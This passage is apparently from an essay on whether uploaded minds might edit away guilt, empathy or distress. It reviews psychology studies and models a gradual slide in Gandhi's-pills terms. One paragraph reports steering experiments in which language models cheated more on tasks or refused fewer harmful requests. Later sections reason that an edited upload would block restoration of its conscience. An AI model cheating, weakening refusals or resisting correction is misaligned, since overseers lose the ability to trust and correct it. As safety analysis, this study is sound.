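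This screening should keep out some obviously dangerous people, and good behavior would be harder to fake through months of living together than on a questionnaire. But the screeners would only learn how finalists behave under close observation in a house full of researchers, whereas a powerful upload would often act unseen.

Feygin and colleagues care so much about who is uploaded first because they expect an upload to develop or be modified until it becomes superintelligent. But their criteria concern the person's character before uploading. They don't discuss what would happen if the upload later deleted the compassion that got it selected, in which case screening would have determined only who made the first edit.

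A compassionate person would probably see that deleting compassion would lead to people getting hurt, and refuse for that reason. Guilt is different, because the people who feel it most also suffer most from it. An upload chosen for its sensitive conscience might find letters about a closed plant unbearable and want its guilt removed more than a less sensitive one would. It could sincerely believe that it would still care about the workers afterwards.

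Shulman also recommends choosing benevolent people as early uploads, but he adds testing and cultivation, and hopes they would form a group able to limit competition before it changed their successors' values. This deals with competitive selection better than screening alone. It also gives the first group so much power that any mistake in choosing them would be very serious.

A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggests editing an upload to make it safer, since researchers with full access to an emulated brain could experiment until they had a more trustworthy mind. The commenter admits that this would mean enslaving someone, and would accept it only to save humanity. Dearnaley mentions requiring uploads to become more aligned in exchange for superhuman abilities. He thinks the technical problem is even harder than aligning an AI, and that persuading every upload to agree would be extremely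 difficult politically.

A more modest rule would leave uploads' moral emotions as they were and forbid uploads to edit them without the consent of outsiders. Someone would have to enforce this rule on every computer that could run a copy. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openly sharing emulation technology would make it safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, which they tentatively think may be possible. If computers are deeply insecure, openness may be more dangerous, because a thief could steal a copy of even the most carefully chosen upload, delete its guilt and put it to work.

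## Whether concern for others could survive a partial edit

An upload that needed outsiders' consent to edit itself would probably ask to remove only the painful parts of caring, rather than to stop caring altogether. It might ask to lose its dread of opening another letter from people affected by a plant closure, while promising to keep wanting the best for them. Bloom recommends something similar for humans when he prefers compassion to shared feeling. The upload could keep this promise only if concern for others works without the pain.

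### Practising compassion

The best-known evidence that concern for others could survive a partial edit comes from an experiment by the neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki and their colleagues. They gave 25 women a one-day course in sharing the feelings of people who suffer, then a one-day course in compassion, with practice at home. Another 28 women took two courses in memory skills instead. According to a summary in *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, the empathy course made the first group feel more empathy and negative emotion when they watched videos of other people. The compassion course then increased their positive emotion and reduced the added distress.

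Brain scans also differed between the two kinds of training. Empathy training increased activity in the anterior insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex, areas that also respond to a person's own pain. Compassion training increased activity in other areas, including the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, a review of such work, describes the finding that empathy and compassion have different bases in the brain as one of the field's significant discoveries.

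The experiment is hard to interpret because every woman learned compassion second, when the distress from the first course might already have been fading. The researchers also didn't assign the women to the two groups at random. If practice was what mattered, we would expect women who practised more at home to have changed more. They didn't, though such a link could easily go undetected in a group of 25.

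A person can feel better while watching somebody suffer without caring about them. An upload might feel warmth while reading letters from ruined suppliers and still do nothing for them. A related experiment by Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) is more encouraging. Women who had taken a compassion course helped other players in a computer game more than women who had trained their memory did.

People seem to be moved by others' suffering when they feel compassion. In *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008) played emotional sounds, including sounds of distress, to novice and expert meditators. During compassion meditation, the sounds widened their pupils and activated brain regions involved in emotion. The researchers had expected this because they thought that cultivating concern for others would make people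 respond more strongly to them. The meditators may have been moved without being upset, but an edit that simply reduced an upload's reactions to suffering might also reduce its compassion.

Later trials haven't separated empathy from compassion very cleanly. In *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a randomised trial of training by phone app, both empathy and compassion changed, but cognitive empathy did not. The gains in compassion for others were small, at roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) compared a four-week compassion course with a placebo that participants believed was a compassion-enhancing hormone. They used a placebo because people may feel more compassionate just from expecting to, and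 they note that nobody understands the training's active ingredients very well. An upload that wanted to keep those ingredients would therefore have trouble finding them.

All these courses also added compassion without removing anything from people's minds, whereas the upload would remove distress and hope that its compassion remained.

### Empathising on request

The upload might instead keep its affective empathy but run it only when called for. Some people with psychopathy may already be in roughly this state. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a 2013 study in which Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy and a comparison group. Participants first watched clips of hands being hurt, then tried to imagine what the person in the clip felt, and finally experienced the same things themselves. When they simply watched, the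 comparison group's brains responded to the clips much as they did to their own pain, but the offenders' brains did not. When the researchers asked them to imagine the other person's feelings, the overlap was similar in both groups.

*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that in most earlier experiments, participants were only asked to look at pictures. The weak reactions of people with psychopathy therefore showed how they normally respond, but not whether they could respond more strongly if they tried.

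This suggests that an upload could recover empathy it had only switched off, but that such empathy might not restrain it well. The offenders apparently had the ability all along, and it didn't stop them from committing crimes, presumably because no one prompted them to imagine their victims' feelings beforehand. An upload could have one copy prompt another to do this before each closure, but that may not help. *Rational, emotional, or both?* leaves open whether deliberately thinking about others' emotions changes the moral decisions of people with psychopathy, and in which direction. The scans also can't show whether the offenders shared the pain or only worked out what it would be like.

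### Less pain and less help

Painkillers come closer to what the upload has in mind. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, gave 45 students an inert pill and told them it was a powerful painkiller. To make this convincing, they gave the students moderate shocks while pretending that these were the strong ones. Another 45 students got no pill. Each student then had 75 chances to help a stranger who was supposedly about to receive six painful shocks. They could rest, or they could squeeze a hand grip hard enough to spare the stranger between one and five of them. (The stranger was working with the researchers and received no shocks.)

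The students who had taken the pill felt their own shocks less. They also helped less often than the other students when their effort would spare the stranger only one shock, but about as often when it would spare the stranger more. When they did help, they squeezed about 2 per cent less hard than the others, although they squeezed just as hard to win money for themselves.

The effect was small, and its cause is uncertain. Earlier experiments had found that placebo painkillers and paracetamol dull people's feelings about the pain of others, but here the two groups rated the stranger's pain as about equally unpleasant to watch. Across all 90 students, those who found it more unpleasant helped more. If you chose two of them at random, the one who found it more unpleasant would be the more helpful about 57 per cent of the time. How intense they judged the stranger's pain to be made no difference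 to how much they helped, which suggests that knowing about the pain wasn't enough to make them help. An analysis that Hartmann and colleagues hadn't planned linked feeling less pain oneself to feeling less for the stranger, and through that to helping less. But people who give low ratings to their own pain may simply give low ratings to everybody's.

If the result holds, an upload without distress might still respond generously to a disaster but stop doing small kindnesses, like paying a struggling supplier a week early. A test using one dramatic case would miss the change, but if the upload makes 1,000 decisions a day, the missing kindnesses could hurt many people slightly.

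Hartmann and colleagues also mention an experiment that temporarily disrupted a part of the cortex that registers bodily sensation. This changed how people's donations varied with the pain they saw in someone else. Feeling may therefore help people judge how much help is needed, as well as prompt them to give it. The experiment also suggests that an upload could weaken its concern for others by accident. With no body to protect, it might switch off its own physical pain without thinking of this as a moral edit.

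Researchers have tried something loosely similar on language models, using a technique called steering to strengthen or weaken internal patterns that correspond to emotion words. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, reviews tests by the AI company Anthropic. Strengthening "desperation" in one Claude model made it cheat more on its tasks, though its writing showed no sign of desperation. In a later model, strengthening positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while strengthening negative ones made the model deliberate more and do less damage. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering models towards joy made them refuse fewer harmful requests, while anger made their language more toxic. Reducing unpleasant emotions therefore doesn't always make a model safer. However, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior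 of LLMs and Agents*, found that some emotional settings improved safety and that the effects don't simply grow with the strength of the emotion. The analogy with uploads is weak. Peiris suspects that the patterns track situations, such as running out of options, and correlate with emotions only because people describe situations in emotional language. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that even harmless-looking steering can make a model less safe, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that these patterns change a model's output without reorganising its attention and motivation, as an emotion does in an animal. An upload would have the mechanisms that do this in animals, and none of these results concerns guilt.

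### How the four edits compare

Removing distress still looks like the least worrying edit. Distress and compassion can move in opposite directions, as they did in Singer and Klimecki's experiment, so removing one needn't remove the other. But the results from the rats that stopped avoiding harm and the students who took the pill suggest that distress contributes to concern for others. An upload that made this edit would probably lose some of that concern, most likely where the harm is small or the need unclear.

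There is less reason for confidence about the empathy edit. The women who learned compassion had only just finished their course, and they could still share other people's feelings. Their experience doesn't show that compassion would last for years in a mind that had lost that ability. Switching empathy off for particular decisions would be safer than deleting it, because Meffert's results suggest that people who don't normally use their empathy can still do so when asked.

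Guilt is harder to divide. The upload would want to keep the wish to make amends and lose the torment, as Harman's guilt-free person does, but the training studies didn't test anything like that. In the trust game, the player kept the promise because of the torment, and only when it was worth more than 3. An upload that cut its guilt from 4 to 2 would cheat but still feel bad about it, and might take the feeling as proof that its conscience was intact. Guilt also seems to predict people's conduct better than affective empathy does, so the guilt edit is more worrying than the empathy edit.

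The full edit is by far the worst because it also removes compassion, which could make up for some of what the upload would lose in any of the other edits.

### Whether the upload would want its feelings back

A bad edit would matter less if the upload noticed its mistake and restored an earlier version of itself. It might well notice, since Damasio's patient Elliot could tell that things no longer moved him as they once had. But the upload would also have to be bothered by the change to want to reverse it.

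People have wishes about their own wishes, such as wanting sweets but wishing they didn't, or disliking homework but wishing they enjoyed it. Byrnes thinks these second-order wishes can arise in two ways. One is ordinary planning, as when someone who wants to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting it until they succeed, because they would stop working on it if they lost interest. The other is Approval Reward, which he thinks produces most of these wishes in humans. It leads people to want roughly the desires that would impress those they look up to, if those people could read their minds.

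If he is right, someone like Ruth wants to feel guilty about lying largely because she would be ashamed not to. An edit that removed her guilt might also remove Approval Reward, if the two share a mechanism. She would then remember having valued her guilt and could explain why, but being without it would no longer bother her, so she would have lost most of her reason for wanting it back.

Ordinary planning might still give the upload a reason to restore what it had lost, depending on what it still cared about. After the empathy edit, it would still want its workers to do well. If it found that it had been overlooking them, it could want its empathy back for the same reason that a short-sighted person wants glasses. This would work less well after the guilt edit, because compassion would help the upload notice when people were hurt but might not help it notice a broken promise that nobody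 found out about. After the full edit, an upload that wanted only to see its company grow would expect guilt and compassion to slow it down, so it would have a good reason to stop anyone from restoring them.

This is an inference from a theory about ordinary people, and Byrnes has said he doesn't know how people with very little Approval Reward think about their own desires. Even in an unedited mind, Approval Reward may not protect the conscience well, because people are often glad to have changed when their friends approve of the change. For example, an upload that admired hard-headed executives might feel proud of deleting its guilt.

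### Gandhi's pills

An upload might also make its edits a little at a time. In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the writer Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows they would if he took it. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still be almost as peaceful as before, so he accepts, and they then offer him another such pill.

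An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are 100 pills, and that after Gandhi takes n of them, the chance that he will kill someone is (n/100)². The first few pills add very little risk, and the later ones add much more. Suppose also that the original Gandhi minds a killing as much as he would mind losing $150 million for his causes, and that each pill lowers this figure by $1.5 million. Before each pill, he compares the $1 million payment with the extra risk of a killing multiplied by the current figure.

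| Pill | Extra chance of a killing | How bad that seems to Gandhi by then | How bad it seems to the original Gandhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 34th | 0.67% | $673,000 | $1,005,000 |
| 51st | 1.01% | $758,000 | $1,515,000 |
| 100th | 1.99% | $30,000 | $2,985,000 |

Gandhi takes every pill, because each time the next one seems less bad to him than losing $1 million, and after the last he is certain to kill. Before taking any, he would have refused to take them all for $100 million, because he minded killing as much as losing $150 million. He would have wanted to stop after the 33rd pill, but by then he minds killing only two-thirds as much, so he wants the 34th.

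Looking ahead helps only if Gandhi does it early enough. After 33 pills, if he considers all the remaining pills together, he will see that they are a bad bargain even by his reduced standards. After 58, he minds killing so little that he would take all the rest even if he foresaw exactly where they led.

The slide also depends on the early pills doing so little harm. If each pill added 1 per cent to the chance of a killing, the original Gandhi would refuse the first one, because it would seem to him as bad as losing $1.5 million. Small edits to a conscience could easily look harmless at first. In the trust game, an upload that started with guilt of 4 could make four cuts of 0.2 each and still keep every promise, so it would conclude from each test that the last cut had been safe. After the sixth cut its guilt would be 2.8, and it would start cheating.

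Byrnes's theory suggests that the desire to be admired could stop the slide. The Gandhi in the table judges each pill only by how much he currently minds killing. If he also still wanted to be someone his friends would admire, he might weigh each pill as the original Gandhi would and stop at 33, even though he minded killing less. For an upload, this would work only if the edits left its Approval Reward alone and it didn't seek admiration from copies that had received the same edits.

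Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to choose a stopping point in advance and arrange a penalty for going past it. An upload could do better by saving a copy of itself before the first edit and letting that copy decide on every later one. Before each further edit, the upload would start a fresh instance of the saved copy, show it what the edited copies had been doing, and ask whether to continue. That instance would judge the 34th pill as the original did and refuse it. Somebody else would have to hold the saved copy and control the power to edit, because copies that had taken 33 pills would want the next one and could stop asking. The arrangement also wouldn't catch changes that nobody proposes, such as those caused by giving more computing power to the least reluctant copies.
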